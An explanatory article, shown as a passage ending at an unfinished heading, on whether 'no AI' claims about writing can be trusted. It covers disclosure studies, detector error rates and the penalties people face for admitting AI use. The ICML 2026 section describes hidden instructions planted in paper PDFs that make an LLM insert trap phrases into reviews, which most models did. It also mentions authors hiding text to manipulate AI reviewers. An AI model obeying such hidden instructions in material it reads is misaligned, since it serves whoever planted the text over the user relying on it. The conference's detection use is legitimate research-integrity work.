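# Can claims that text or code contains no AI-generated content be trusted?

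## What does a "no AI" claim assert?

A no-AI claim is a declaration by the maker of a work that no generative AI went into it, or no more than a stated minimum. It can be a statement, pledge, badge or signed term. Such claims spread after late 2022, when chatbots that write fluent prose and working code came into general use. Authors print them in their books, academic reviewers agree to them before they see a paper, and programmers make them about code they contribute to shared projects. Readers usually have only the finished text by which to judge the claim.

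A "no AI" claim can mean several things. In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gave some of its peer reviewers a rule about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The short version reads, "Use of LLMs for reviewing is strictly prohibited." A reviewer who agrees to this may understand that no LLM will write the review, or that none will reword it, explain a hard passage of the paper, or search for related work. On the strictest reading, the reviewer may not use any software that contains an LLM, which would exclude many search engines and grammar checkers. The full text resolves some of this ambiguity by extending the ban to every stage of reviewing and exempting "inadvertent use" in tools not traditionally built on LLMs, such as web search and grammar checkers. Reviewers who let a grammar checker rewrite a whole paragraph must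 still decide whether that was inadvertent.

An LLM is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that writes prose or code in response to a request. The model uses the request and the text so far to assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The model follows the same procedure whether it is fixing a comma, translating a letter, listing the objections to an argument or drafting the argument itself, so a reader who knows only that somebody "used an LLM" knows little about what the model contributed.

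### From spell-checking to full drafting

Software can give a writer minor help, such as correcting typos and punctuation, or more substantial help, such as translating a finished draft, looking up sources, or suggesting topics and counter-arguments. It can also replace the writer's sentences with smoother ones or, at the far end of the range, draft the entire piece from a one-line request. Text is AI-edited if a person wrote it and an LLM then reworded it, and AI-generated if an LLM produced the wording. Heavy enough editing turns AI-edited text into AI-generated text, but there is no fixed point at which this happens.

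The STM Association, a publishers' trade body, sorts AI uses into nine activities in its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025). One is correcting language, which includes the use of spelling and grammar checkers. Another is drafting, which covers generating text from a prompt and any use of AI to "significantly expand on or rewrite text". Translation and finding references are separate activities. Whether a rewording tool counts as correction or drafting therefore depends on the word "significantly", which the classification does not define. It also leaves "AI" undefined, because opinions vary on whether a traditional spell-checker counts. The classification does not cover brainstorming or other uses of AI in the research itself.

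### Who had the ideas and who wrote the words

The range combines two separate matters, the source of the ideas and the source of the wording. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Value Over Language Model*, imagine a peer reviewer who reads a paper closely and finds that a proof fails in one case and that a comparison used the wrong settings. She gives these points to an LLM, which expands them into a full review. The criticism is all hers, although the model wrote nearly all the words. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a set of recommendations for research in information theory, discusses the reverse case, in which mathematicians develop most of a proof themselves but take one decisive lemma (an intermediate result) from an AI system. Even if they check the lemma and write every line of the paper, the lemma remains an AI contribution: "Human verification does not change the origin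 of the argument."

Sharma and colleagues propose a way to measure the contribution of ideas separately from the prose. Their software breaks a document into its separate claims and has an LLM rebuild the document from them, then does the same with a baseline document that the LLM wrote from the task description alone. It calculates how improbable each rebuilt text is according to a model given only that description. If the text rebuilt from the person's document is less probable, the software deletes some of the claims and tries again, until a statistical test can no longer distinguish the two. The score is the share of claims deleted, so a document with 30 per cent of its claims remaining scores 0.7. In tests on news articles, peer reviews and essays, the method separated documents built on human ideas from documents an LLM had produced from a generic request, even when an LLM might have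 written the prose of both. However, a high score does not quite prove that the ideas were human, since the unexpected content could have come from a different AI system, and a person with commonplace ideas will score low.

Ideas and wording can each come from a person or from an AI, which makes four combinations. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 184 people could remember which combination they had used. Each participant put together 40 short ideas for solving practical problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean, and a sentence about each idea. They had to take half the ideas and half the sentences from a chatbot. About a week later, the researchers showed them the sentences and asked where each idea and its wording had come from. The table gives the estimated chance of a right answer.

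| Source of the idea | Source of the wording | Right about the idea | Right about the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

The second row matters most for no-AI claims. Participants more often than not remembered an idea as their own when the chatbot had supplied it and they had written the sentence. They also overrated their accuracy, by 12 per cent for ideas and 6 per cent for wording. A person can therefore deny AI help in good faith and be wrong. The task was artificial, with dozens of one-sentence items in a single sitting, and someone who had a chatbot draft a whole chapter is unlikely to forget it. The result is relevant to smaller borrowings, such as a suggested example or line of argument that a writer has since put into their own words.

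### Denials, pledges, badges and silence

An explicit denial concerns a finished work. Alan Finkel, formerly Australia's Chief Scientist, declared in a book in 2023 that he had written it without AI, according to the Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford. A pledge is made before the work exists. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference's reviewers had explicitly agreed in advance to their rules on LLM use. A reviewer can make such a pledge sincerely and break it months later when a deadline is close, so it is evidence of what the reviewer intended, and only indirectly of what happened.

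A badge or signed licence ties the claim to an organisation's own definition. Finkel later co-founded ProudlyHuman, which certifies books and other works. Its applicants declare that they used no generative AI beyond a minimal (*de minimis*) level. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, licenses a mark under its own definition of human authorship. Neither mark requires its holder to have used no AI at all.

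Silence about AI amounts to a claim that none was used only where a rule requires makers to disclose its use. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) required authors in 2026 to disclose any use of an LLM, so a paper without a statement implies that its authors used none. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found statements in 64 per cent of the papers submitted. Some of the remaining authors will have used no LLM, and others may have missed the rule, forgotten it, or assumed that it did not cover grammar checks, so a missing statement is not necessarily a lie. Unlike silence, a denial shows at least that somebody considered the question and chose an answer.

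The same caution applies to figures on disclosure. *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that Peking University researchers found only 76 of more than 75,000 papers disclosed the use of AI writing tools, though 70 per cent of journals had rules on the matter. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) compares a survey in which 81 per cent of 816 researchers said they had used AI in their work with a count of medical education articles, about 2.5 per cent of which carried a disclosure statement. These gaps make widespread non-disclosure very likely, but they can't be used to count false claims, because the survey covered researchers' work in general while the count covered particular articles by other people, and because publishers' rules commonly exempt language correction.

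Even an outright denial is often cheap talk, the game theorists' term for a statement that costs the same to make whether it is true or false. Mohapatra and Pruthi found one paragraph, word for word, in 95 separate ICLR submissions. It admitted that an LLM had polished the writing and denied that it had any part in the ideas, methods or experimental design. All 95 denials may be true. The paragraph cannot help a reader to tell, since an author who had taken a hypothesis from a chatbot could have pasted it in just as easily. (Pangram, a commercial program for detecting AI writing, classed the paragraph itself as AI-generated.)

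Even a claim that is as easy to make falsely as truthfully is some evidence when the speaker has little to gain from lying. When the gain is large, a claim adds little unless it is harder or riskier to make falsely. ProudlyHuman's fee does not create this difference, because honest and dishonest applicants both pay it. Its inspection of the text might, to the extent that dishonest applicants fail more often. Penalties can also make lying riskier. An ICML reviewer who broke the rule risked the rejection of their own submitted papers. If the organisers catch a false claim with probability *p* and the penalty is worth *L* to the person who made it, the expected penalty is *p* × *L*, and lying will tempt anyone who stands to gain more than that. When *p* is near zero, even a severe penalty makes a false pledge little riskier than a false statement in a preface.

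### Two kinds of error

Someone checking a no-AI claim can mistakenly disbelieve an honest writer or accept a false claim. In a hypothetical example, 100 texts carry such a claim, but an LLM wrote 20 of them. An editor runs all 100 through a detector, which is software that estimates from the text alone whether an LLM wrote it.

| | Labelled AI | Labelled human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM wrote it | 18 | 2 | 20 |
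| Person wrote it | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly labels as AI, here 4 of 80, or 5 per cent. The false negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that it wrongly labels as human, here 2 of 20, or 10 per cent. The base rate is the share of AI-written texts in the whole set, here 20 per cent, and it affects how often an AI label is wrong. People wrote 4 of the 22 texts labelled AI, so an accusation based on the label would be wrong about one time in five. If only 5 of the 100 texts were AI-written, slightly more than half of the accusations based on the same detector would be wrong.

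All of these rates assume a fixed rule for which row a text belongs in. Suppose the writers of ten texts that the detector passed had asked an LLM to polish their prose. Under a total ban, those ten texts belong in the top row. The base rate then rises to 30 per cent and the false negative rate to 40 per cent (12 of 30), even though the texts and the software are the same.

### Where people draw the line

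People disagree about where to draw the line. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2025) describes two surveys of past reviewers, run before the conference set its rules. In the survey that offered a total ban as an option, about 40 per cent strongly preferred to review under the ban and about 30 per cent strongly preferred a rule that let them use LLMs for some tasks. These percentages are rough because only 74 of the 500 people approached replied. Across both surveys, around 70 per cent said they were likely to have an LLM polish text they had written themselves.

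Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists how necessary it is to disclose AI help with 21 research tasks, on a scale from 1 (no need) to 5 (always). Generating synthetic data had the highest average rating, at 4.02. Proposing new hypotheses averaged 3.54, translating a paper 3.31, writing or editing code 2.96, and editing a paper for readability below 2.5. Ratings rose by about half a point when the AI did most of the work under loose supervision, and fell by nearly as much when the human stayed firmly in charge. The respondents were volunteers from one field, and their answers differed widely. Actual practice is almost the opposite of what their averages suggest, since 96.5 per cent of the ICLR disclosures mentioned editing, one of the uses respondents thought least necessary to disclose.

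Readers and writers also differ on whether AI use should be disclosed. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, gave each of 727 Americans a short description of an AI-assisted text, from either the reader's or the writer's side, and asked whether the writer should disclose the AI's use. When the writer had let the AI take the lead, the odds of a yes were about 80 per cent lower from the writer's side. By the study's coefficients, the gap nearly disappears when the writer steered the AI towards a definite plan. Readers and writers therefore disagree most about the texts that readers most want labelled. Readers were also more likely to want disclosure when the writer pasted in AI text with few changes, or could not have produced the piece alone. The writer's effort and the text's purpose made no detectable difference. These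 were judgements about imagined situations, and real writers with something to lose may see even less need to disclose.

Part of the trouble is that the usual question is coarse. In *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?*, Fang and Lee (2025) separate disclosure, a yes or no on whether AI was involved, from attribution, an account of what it did and how much. A no-AI claim is a "no" to the disclosure question, and an honest person can give it while disagreeing with the reader about what counts as AI involvement. For example, Fang, Wen and Lee disclosed that they used Grammarly to check grammar throughout their own paper and ChatGPT occasionally to make sentences more fluent. Had they called the paper "written without AI", many of Mohapatra and Pruthi's respondents would have seen little that needed mentioning, while anyone applying ICML's ban would have called the statement false.

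## How often are claims of no AI use false?

Measuring how often no-AI claims are false requires knowing how many people made the claim and having independent evidence of whether they used AI. Most studies of hidden AI use lack one or the other. The ICML 2026 conference comes closest to providing both, because its organisers had reviewers agree to a ban on LLMs and then set a trap to catch anyone who broke it.

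### The hidden phrases at ICML 2026

ICML banned all its reviewers from using LLMs in 2025, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), a study of the following year's conference. For 2026 the organisers introduced two policies. Policy A kept the ban. Policy B let reviewers use an LLM to understand a paper, find related work and polish a finished review, but not to judge the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or draft the review. Reviewers said which policy they preferred, and authors said whether their papers had to be reviewed under Policy A. Each reviewer then had to follow the same policy for every paper they reviewed.

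The organisers assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said either policy was acceptable. Reviewers who strongly preferred to use an LLM could therefore do so openly, within limits, and had little reason to make a false promise. But ICML required reviewers whose own papers had to be reviewed under Policy A to be willing to follow it themselves, so some of them may have accepted the ban to get AI-free reviews.

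To detect LLM-written reviews, the organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. In the paper's PDF, they hid an instruction to include both phrases in the review, which an LLM could read but a human reader could not see. If a reviewer uploaded the file to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form, the phrases would usually appear in the review. The chance of drawing any particular pair was below one in ten billion, so a person writing unaided was very unlikely to use both. The organisers put the probability of even one wrong flag across all the reviews written under Policy A at one in 10,000. A person also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had merely noticed the hidden text and mentioned it. The organisers did not use a general AI detector, and the method did not depend on whether the prose sounded machine-written.

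ICML found both phrases in 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the conference's total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use an LLM. The organisers deleted these reviews. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were designated "reciprocal reviewers", who reviewed other people's work in connection with a submission of their own. The organisers rejected the 497 papers connected to them, about 2 per cent of all submissions. Some of those caught wrote to the organisers to admit what they had done.

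Only 51 of the 506 reviewers had the phrases in more than half of their reviews. The count doesn't show whether the others used a chatbot for one or two papers, perhaps late in the process, or used one throughout and escaped detection in most of their reviews.

This figure is a minimum. The method caught reviewers who gave the whole PDF to an LLM and copied its output with little change. It could not catch a reviewer who typed questions about the paper into a chatbot, reworded the answer, or had an LLM polish a review without showing it the paper. Models also did not always follow the hidden instruction, though most did more than 80 per cent of the time in the organisers' tests. The trap was publicly known for almost the whole review period, so anyone who had heard of it could look for the hidden text and delete it.

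### A rate per pledge

The announcement of these results gives no total for the reviewers under Policy A, but other figures allow a rough estimate of the rate. The 795 flagged reviews were about 1 per cent of all reviews, which implies a total of roughly 80,000. *How reviewers used LLMs at ICML 2026* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that authors required Policy A for 7,041 of the 23,918 main-track papers, and that the organisers switched another 1,686 to it at random as an experiment. Together these make up a little over 36 per cent of the papers. If the same share of reviews came under the ban, the trap caught just under 3 per cent of about 29,000 reviews. If each reviewer wrote four to six reviews, some 5,000 to 7,000 people had made the pledge, and the trap caught roughly 7 to 10 per cent of them. The true percentage is lower if Policy A reviewers also took papers that were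 open to either policy, as the published rules allowed.

Reviewers' admissions suggest that far more broke the rule. After the conference, the organisers ran an anonymous survey that drew 1,486 responses. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* reports that 22.5 per cent of respondents who had reviewed under Policy A said they had used an LLM.

The survey's estimate is consistent with the lower one from the trap because the survey covered more kinds of use. Its questions covered reviewing activities one by one, so a reviewer who had a chatbot explain a difficult proof and then wrote the review alone could report that use, even though it would leave no hidden phrase in the review. Under the strict wording of Policy A, both that reviewer and one who pasted in a whole AI-written review broke the promise. Many authors who asked for an AI-free review would presumably mind the pasted review much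 more.

Most reviewers did not answer the survey, which weakens its findings. Those with strong opinions about LLMs may have been more likely to reply, and some who broke the rule will have denied it even anonymously. I would treat 22.5 per cent as a rough estimate that could be too high or too low. Even so, two quite different methods both found that a substantial minority broke their pledge, although they had volunteered for the ban or at least had not objected to it.

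The ban may still have restrained some reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues found that reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5 to 7 per cent longer, and that readers rated them very slightly higher. Papers received almost the same scores under both policies, which surprised the organisers, who have no firm explanation. Widespread cheating under the ban would narrow the difference between the policies, but so would light use of LLMs under the permissive policy, or use that changed the wording of reviews but not their verdicts.

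### Objections to the trap

The method has critics, though the best-documented complaints are about NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, which adopted it later in 2026. NeurIPS forbids reviewers to upload papers to chatbots, to protect confidentiality, but lets them use chatbots for background research. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, who objected that a trap that "presumes bad faith" damages the relationship that reviewing depends on.

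Auer sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents when he reviews, which makes some hidden text visible. When he found instructions to an LLM in a paper, he thought its authors were trying to manipulate AI reviewers, as some authors have tried to do, and recommended rejection. He withdrew the recommendation only after he found the same thing in a second paper and read about it online. Other reviewers might have rejected an innocent paper and never learned of the mistake. The NeurIPS committee replied that it was writing to every reviewer who noticed the prompts to tell them not to penalise the paper. It would not discuss the details because that would make the trap less effective.

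Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed, and called it a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review untouched. Her finding also raises doubts about false positives. The Transmitter's examples of phrases from NeurIPS include "The claims of the paper", which a human reviewer could easily write. ICML's tiny error rate came from drawing a new pair of phrases for each paper from a very large dictionary, so it would not apply to a conference that used stock phrases throughout.

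Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, replied that hidden prompts are "viable and feasible" and that researchers, tired of colleagues pasting in AI reviews, had shown "overwhelming support". His reply only partly addresses the complaint about mistrust. Reviewers may support hidden prompts because they already distrust one another, and ICML's results gave them some reason for that distrust.

### Signed statements in admissions essays

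*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) also studied an explicit promise and found a much higher rate. The researchers obtained 7,462 applications submitted between 2020 and 2025 to an American master's programme in public policy. Every applicant signed a statement that they had received no prohibited help with writing or translation, and from 2023 the statement also ruled out using generative AI. Each application contained five essays of 250 to 500 words.

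The researchers ran the essays through GPTZero, a commercial detector, and counted only those it labelled "AI written" with high confidence. In 2025, 56 per cent of applicants had at least one such essay. The detector flagged almost no essays from the three application cycles before ChatGPT's release, which is good evidence that it was not simply mistaking human writing for AI writing. A second detector, Pangram, gave similar results.

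A detector estimated these broken promises, so nobody can be certain about any one applicant. Uncertainty over definitions matters less here than elsewhere, because GPTZero's "AI written" label includes essays that a person wrote and an LLM then rewrote, and the signed statement ruled those out too. The estimate leaves out applicants who took ideas or a few sentences from a chatbot, which the statement also forbade, so Isley and colleagues think it is too low.

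The 56 per cent includes anyone with at least one flagged essay out of five, so it does not mean that most applicants had a chatbot write everything. In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, applicants with any flagged essays had an average of 2.32, less than half of the five they submitted.

Several differences may explain why the rate was so much higher than at ICML. The programme did not screen essays with a detector or systematically try to find and punish violations, whereas ICML's reviewers could lose their own papers and had probably heard about the trap. Applicants also couldn't choose a policy that permitted AI use, as ICML's reviewers could. Many were writing in a second language, and 69.3 per cent of international applicants had a flagged essay, compared with 38.6 per cent of domestic ones. Because of these differences, the comparison can't show how much enforcement alone would achieve. But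 the high rate does suggest that a signature alone is very weak evidence of no AI use in a competition where AI help is useful and nobody checks.

### Silence in journals

Most other research concerns people who said nothing about AI. The figure of 76 disclosures in some 75,000 papers published since 2023 comes from *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025). Of the 5,114 leading journals whose policies He and Bu examined, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 1,529 had no policy that they could find, 27 banned AI outright and 2 allowed it without disclosure. The researchers then estimated the proportion of the journals' text that was written by AI, using a statistical method that gives an overall figure for a large batch of papers without deciding which ones contain AI-written text. The proportion rose just as fast in journals with a policy as in those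 without one.

Disclosure of AI use also rose, from 0.01 per cent of papers in early 2023 to 0.43 per cent in the first quarter of 2025. In that quarter, the estimated proportion of AI text was about 40 times the disclosure rate. He and Bu conclude that only one paper disclosed AI use for every 40 that showed signs of it.

That ratio is only a rough guide because it divides a share of text by a share of papers. If many papers each contain a little AI text, more papers have undisclosed AI use than the ratio implies. The method also cannot distinguish text that AI polished from text that AI drafted. The disclosure count may be too low, because He and Bu counted statements in the methods and acknowledgements sections, but their own review of policies found that journals often ask for the statement in a separate section just before the references. Some authors will also have submitted their papers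 before the journal had any disclosure rule.

He and Bu therefore measured missing disclosures against an estimate for the whole group, which doesn't identify individual authors. About two-thirds of the 76 disclosures appeared in journals with an AI policy, and about 70 per cent of the journals had one. A policy seems to have made little difference to whether authors disclosed AI use, assuming the journals with policies published a proportionate share of the papers.

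### Newspapers and parliaments

Newspapers usually have no rule requiring disclosure of AI use. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers had published online in the summer of 2025. Pangram classed about 9 per cent of them as wholly or partly AI-generated. The researchers then checked 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that 7 acknowledged any use of AI.

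Some members of the team work for Pangram Labs, which sells the detector and benefits from favourable results, but the team also reported checks on its accuracy. Pangram flagged only 5 of 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when almost nobody was writing them with an LLM. On a separate set of 1,000 articles, GPTZero agreed with 98.4 per cent of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78.4 per cent of its "AI" labels, probably in part because the two programs treat mixed texts differently. The 9 per cent is therefore a reasonably well-supported estimate from a detector, and the 7 in 200 is a count of missing disclosures among articles that the detector had picked out.

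Neither figure is a rate of false claims. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, so they had promised readers nothing about its use. Two newspapers banned generative AI, and their two flagged articles are the only ones in the sample that might have broken a published ban. That is far too few to estimate a rate.

The audit also found cases showing that a false claim can be made honestly or merely implied. In one article that Pangram classed as human-written, a quotation from a source appeared to be AI-generated. The reporter could honestly have said that no AI was used, but the article would still have contained AI text. Another outlet consisted entirely of AI-generated articles under the names of invented reporters. Those bylines implied that a person had written each article, even without an explicit no-AI claim.

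Editors of opinion pages depend on the word of outside contributors. At the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, Pangram flagged about 4.5 per cent of opinion pieces in the summer of 2025, compared with 0.7 per cent of news articles. Most of the flagged opinion writers were occasional contributors, and few were regular columnists. Russell and colleagues suggest that newspapers ask contributors for a statement about AI use when they submit an article. Such a statement would at least be a claim that someone could later test.

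Members of parliament have non-binding guidelines. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on written statements to the British parliament from 2014 to 2020, Swedish parliamentary motions from 2014 to mid-2021, and LLM-written versions of some of these texts. They then applied it to later documents, first checking each text as a whole and then looking for any paragraph that seemed AI-generated.

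| | First period | Latest period |
|---|---|---|
| UK, whole text | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| Sweden, whole text | 0.03% | 6.5% |
| UK, at least one paragraph | 2.4% | 15.5% |
| Sweden, at least one paragraph | 1.0% | 9.4% |

The first period is 2021 for the UK and the 2021–22 session for Sweden, before ChatGPT existed, so those figures are essentially false alarms. The latest is early 2026 for the UK and the 2025–26 session for Sweden. The whole-text results are more reliable, because the detector made almost no mistakes on the early documents. The paragraph results need more caution, because the UK rate had already risen to 3.5 per cent in 2022, and nearly all of that year was before ChatGPT's release. Some of the later increase may therefore reflect changes in subject or style, though it is hard to explain a jump to 15.5 per cent by those changes alone.

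Suvanto and colleagues searched the documents for words such as "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and "language model" and read every match, but found no disclosure of AI use. They call this "an egregious violation" of the guidelines if their detections are correct. That seems too strong, since they describe the guidelines as neither binding nor mandatory. The study estimates AI use with a detector, but it does not show that any politician claimed to have written without AI.

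### When disclosure and detection disagree

All these comparisons assume that detectors and disclosure statements identify roughly the same thing. *AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. Fourie gathered economics working papers (research papers circulated before formal publication) from 24 series. For 13,713 papers issued since the start of 2023, he had results from both a text search for statements that the authors had used generative AI and a detector trained on economics prose.

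| | Flagged by the detector | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use disclosed | 137 | 855 | 992 |
| No disclosure found | 1,002 | 11,719 | 12,721 |
| Total | 1,139 | 12,574 | 13,713 |

Only about one in seven papers that disclosed AI use were flagged, and only about one in eight flagged papers disclosed AI use. If disclosure and flagging were unrelated, we would expect 82 papers to be in both groups. The actual number, 137, is not much higher.

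Seven in eight of the flagged economics papers disclosed no AI use, but another 855 papers disclosed AI use and were not flagged, which suggests that much of the mismatch is not concealment. About four in five of the disclosures that Fourie could classify mentioned coding, data work, literature searches or analysis, which leave no mark on the prose of an introduction. Authors who had an LLM tidy their sentences may have thought it too trivial to report, even though it is the kind of use most likely to trigger a detector. Presumably, some of the 1,002 papers that were flagged but had no disclosure are false alarms, and others have authors who let an LLM draft their text and chose not to disclose it. The table does not distinguish between these groups.

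The papers that would matter most here are those whose authors stated that they had *not* used AI. Fourie's coding rules recognise such statements as a separate category, but the comparison with the detector has no separate row for them. It therefore gives neither the number of denials nor the share of them that the detector flagged, and a reader cannot derive a rate of false denials from it. Language models also did most of the classification, without independent human validation, so the counts themselves contain some error. (Fourie's own paper discloses that Google's Gemini drafted its text.)

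Fourie found that 6.2 per cent of the economics papers disclosed AI use in the first half of 2025, more than ten times the rate that He and Bu found in journals at the start of that year. By July to October 2026, the rate in economics papers had reached 21 per cent. The gap between the two studies comes partly from the difference in fields and partly from their methods, since Fourie searched whole papers for any kind of AI use, while He and Bu looked for help with writing in particular sections. A low disclosure rate can therefore result from a narrow search as well as from authors' reluctance to disclose.

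Computer scientists disclose AI use far more often still. As mentioned earlier, 64 per cent of ICLR submissions included a statement, and the conference encouraged authors to give AI use its own section. Mohapatra and Pruthi found statements for 40 per cent of the papers accepted in 2025 at EMNLP, a language-processing conference where authors could disclose either in the paper or on a submission checklist. Neither conference enforced its rule strictly. These figures show that some researchers do admit to using AI, and they suggest that people are readier to do so where the practice is common and the venue provides an obvious place for disclosure.

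They count statements but do not measure whether the statements are true. Almost half of the ICLR disclosures also listed tasks for which the authors had not used AI, including a paragraph that appeared word for word in 95 submissions. That is roughly 6,000 partial no-AI claims at one conference in one year, most of them about work that leaves no trace in the prose. Mohapatra and Pruthi did not test whether these claims were true, and a detector that reads only the finished text could not have tested them either.

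## Why do people conceal AI use?

People usually lose some trust or esteem when they admit to using AI, and this disclosure penalty gives them a reason to hide their use. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers vary what they tell people about AI's part in a piece of work and measure how opinions of the work or its maker change.

### The cost of admitting it

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 such experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, for *The transparency dilemma* (2025). In every one, participants put less trust in people or firms that disclosed AI use. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust in a professor fell by 16 per cent when they learned that the professor had graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when their advertisements disclosed AI use,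 and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less when the designers disclosed it. *I Use AI at Work*, the researchers' own summary for the Mexican business school EGADE, lists legal analysts and hiring managers among the other participants, and routine emails, job application letters and estimates of tax refunds among the tasks.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a loss of legitimacy, the perception that someone's conduct is proper for the setting. People expect a human to do certain work, and they learn from an admission of AI use that a human did not do it. Glessmer (2025), in a blog post on the paper, picks out two comparisons that support this explanation. Students trusted a teacher who graded with AI less than one who used a human teaching assistant, so they were not objecting only to delegation. Participants also trusted a person who used AI less than an AI system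 doing the same task alone, so distrust of the technology is not the whole explanation either.

In a smaller follow-up on what people find improper, Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a dismissal notice from the managing director to a colleague. Some learned that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Trust in him averaged 2.38 among those told about ChatGPT and 2.81 among the others, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation. The disclosure also made him seem less committed to his job, less authentic and less typical in how he worked. The loss of trust might be smaller for a routine memo, which calls for less of a personal touch than a dismissal.

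In the original experiments, trust fell even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed the output, and whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate reacted less strongly, but frequent AI users reacted about as strongly as anyone else.

Disclosing AI use lowered trust, but trust fell furthest when a third party revealed it, for example after running a detector. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann conclude that being upfront "may ultimately be a better policy". That depends on how likely exposure is, because someone who hides AI use and is never found out loses no trust.

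### Stories, letters and news

Readers also think less of the work itself. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants. Participants rated poems and stories after learning that a person, an AI model or the two together had written them. Believing that AI was involved lowered ratings by an average of 6.2 per cent, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing*, an announcement from Berg's business school at the University of Michigan.

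*People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments in which participants rated creative writing lower when they were told AI had produced it. The researchers tried to remove this penalty by swapping human characters for aliens and robots, giving the AI a name and a gender, and having participants first read articles about its impressive abilities, but nothing worked reliably. Participants judged a story just as harshly when told that a person had written it with AI help as when told that AI had written it alone, even when it was really an award-winning story by a human author. Perceived authenticity best explained the lower ratings. The same team's first report, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), had found a penalty for emotional first-person poems but no meaningful one for short stories, and the later experiments overturned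 the finding on short stories.

ChatGPT wrote the texts in nearly all of these experiments, so participants who were told that a person wrote them were responding to a false no-AI claim. That claim led them to give the work higher marks. The 6.2 per cent roughly measures how much a fiction writer gains from making such a claim.

*Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa et al., 2026) compared six kinds of writing: persuading, interacting with others, reflecting, describing, exploring a question and imagining. In the study, 261 people in Japan each read four texts and rated the supposed author of each one. The researchers then told them that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, highlighted those sentences, and asked them to rate the author again. The percentages were invented, since an LLM had written every text. The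 final analysis covered 990 pairs of ratings.

Participants rated the author as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable as the stated share of AI rose. Except on competence, ratings fell most for personal messages, such as a thank-you letter or a note to a friend in hospital. On seven-point scales, these messages lost about a third of a point more per question on trustworthiness than factual descriptions did, and half a point more on likability. Even a small share of AI could matter in messages meant to be sincere. One participant, told that AI accounted for 10 per cent of an apology letter, wrote, "I can't help but question whether it's truly sincere."

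The penalty was smaller when the stated AI share was lower and when readers rated their own understanding of AI highly. Of the 183 comments that called the AI's role acceptable or supportive, 125 concerned texts with a stated AI share below half. This seems to conflict with Schilke and Reimann's finding that softer wording fails, but a modest role for AI may reduce the penalty without removing it. Readers may also believe a researcher who says AI wrote 10 per cent of a text but doubt a writer who says AI only proofread it. Some participants thought better of the author after being told that AI had written none of the text, so this study also found a reward for a false no-AI claim.

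The penalty can be much smaller for news. Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Transparency?*, showed 1,970 people the same human-written health article. A line saying that AI tools had assisted lowered its ratings by less than 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. About a fifth of the participants could not correctly recall whether they had seen the line, which probably weakened the effect. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a study of 40 news readers, trust fell after a detailed account of how AI had contributed but not after a one-line disclosure, though a study this small could easily have missed a slight drop. Labelling a story "AI-generated" lowered trust by between 7 and 14 percentage points in two experiments with more than 4,000 people, described in UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma*. A journalist who wants to follow a disclosure rule and lose as little trust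 as possible therefore has reason to keep the statement short and vague.

### Shame in anonymous surveys

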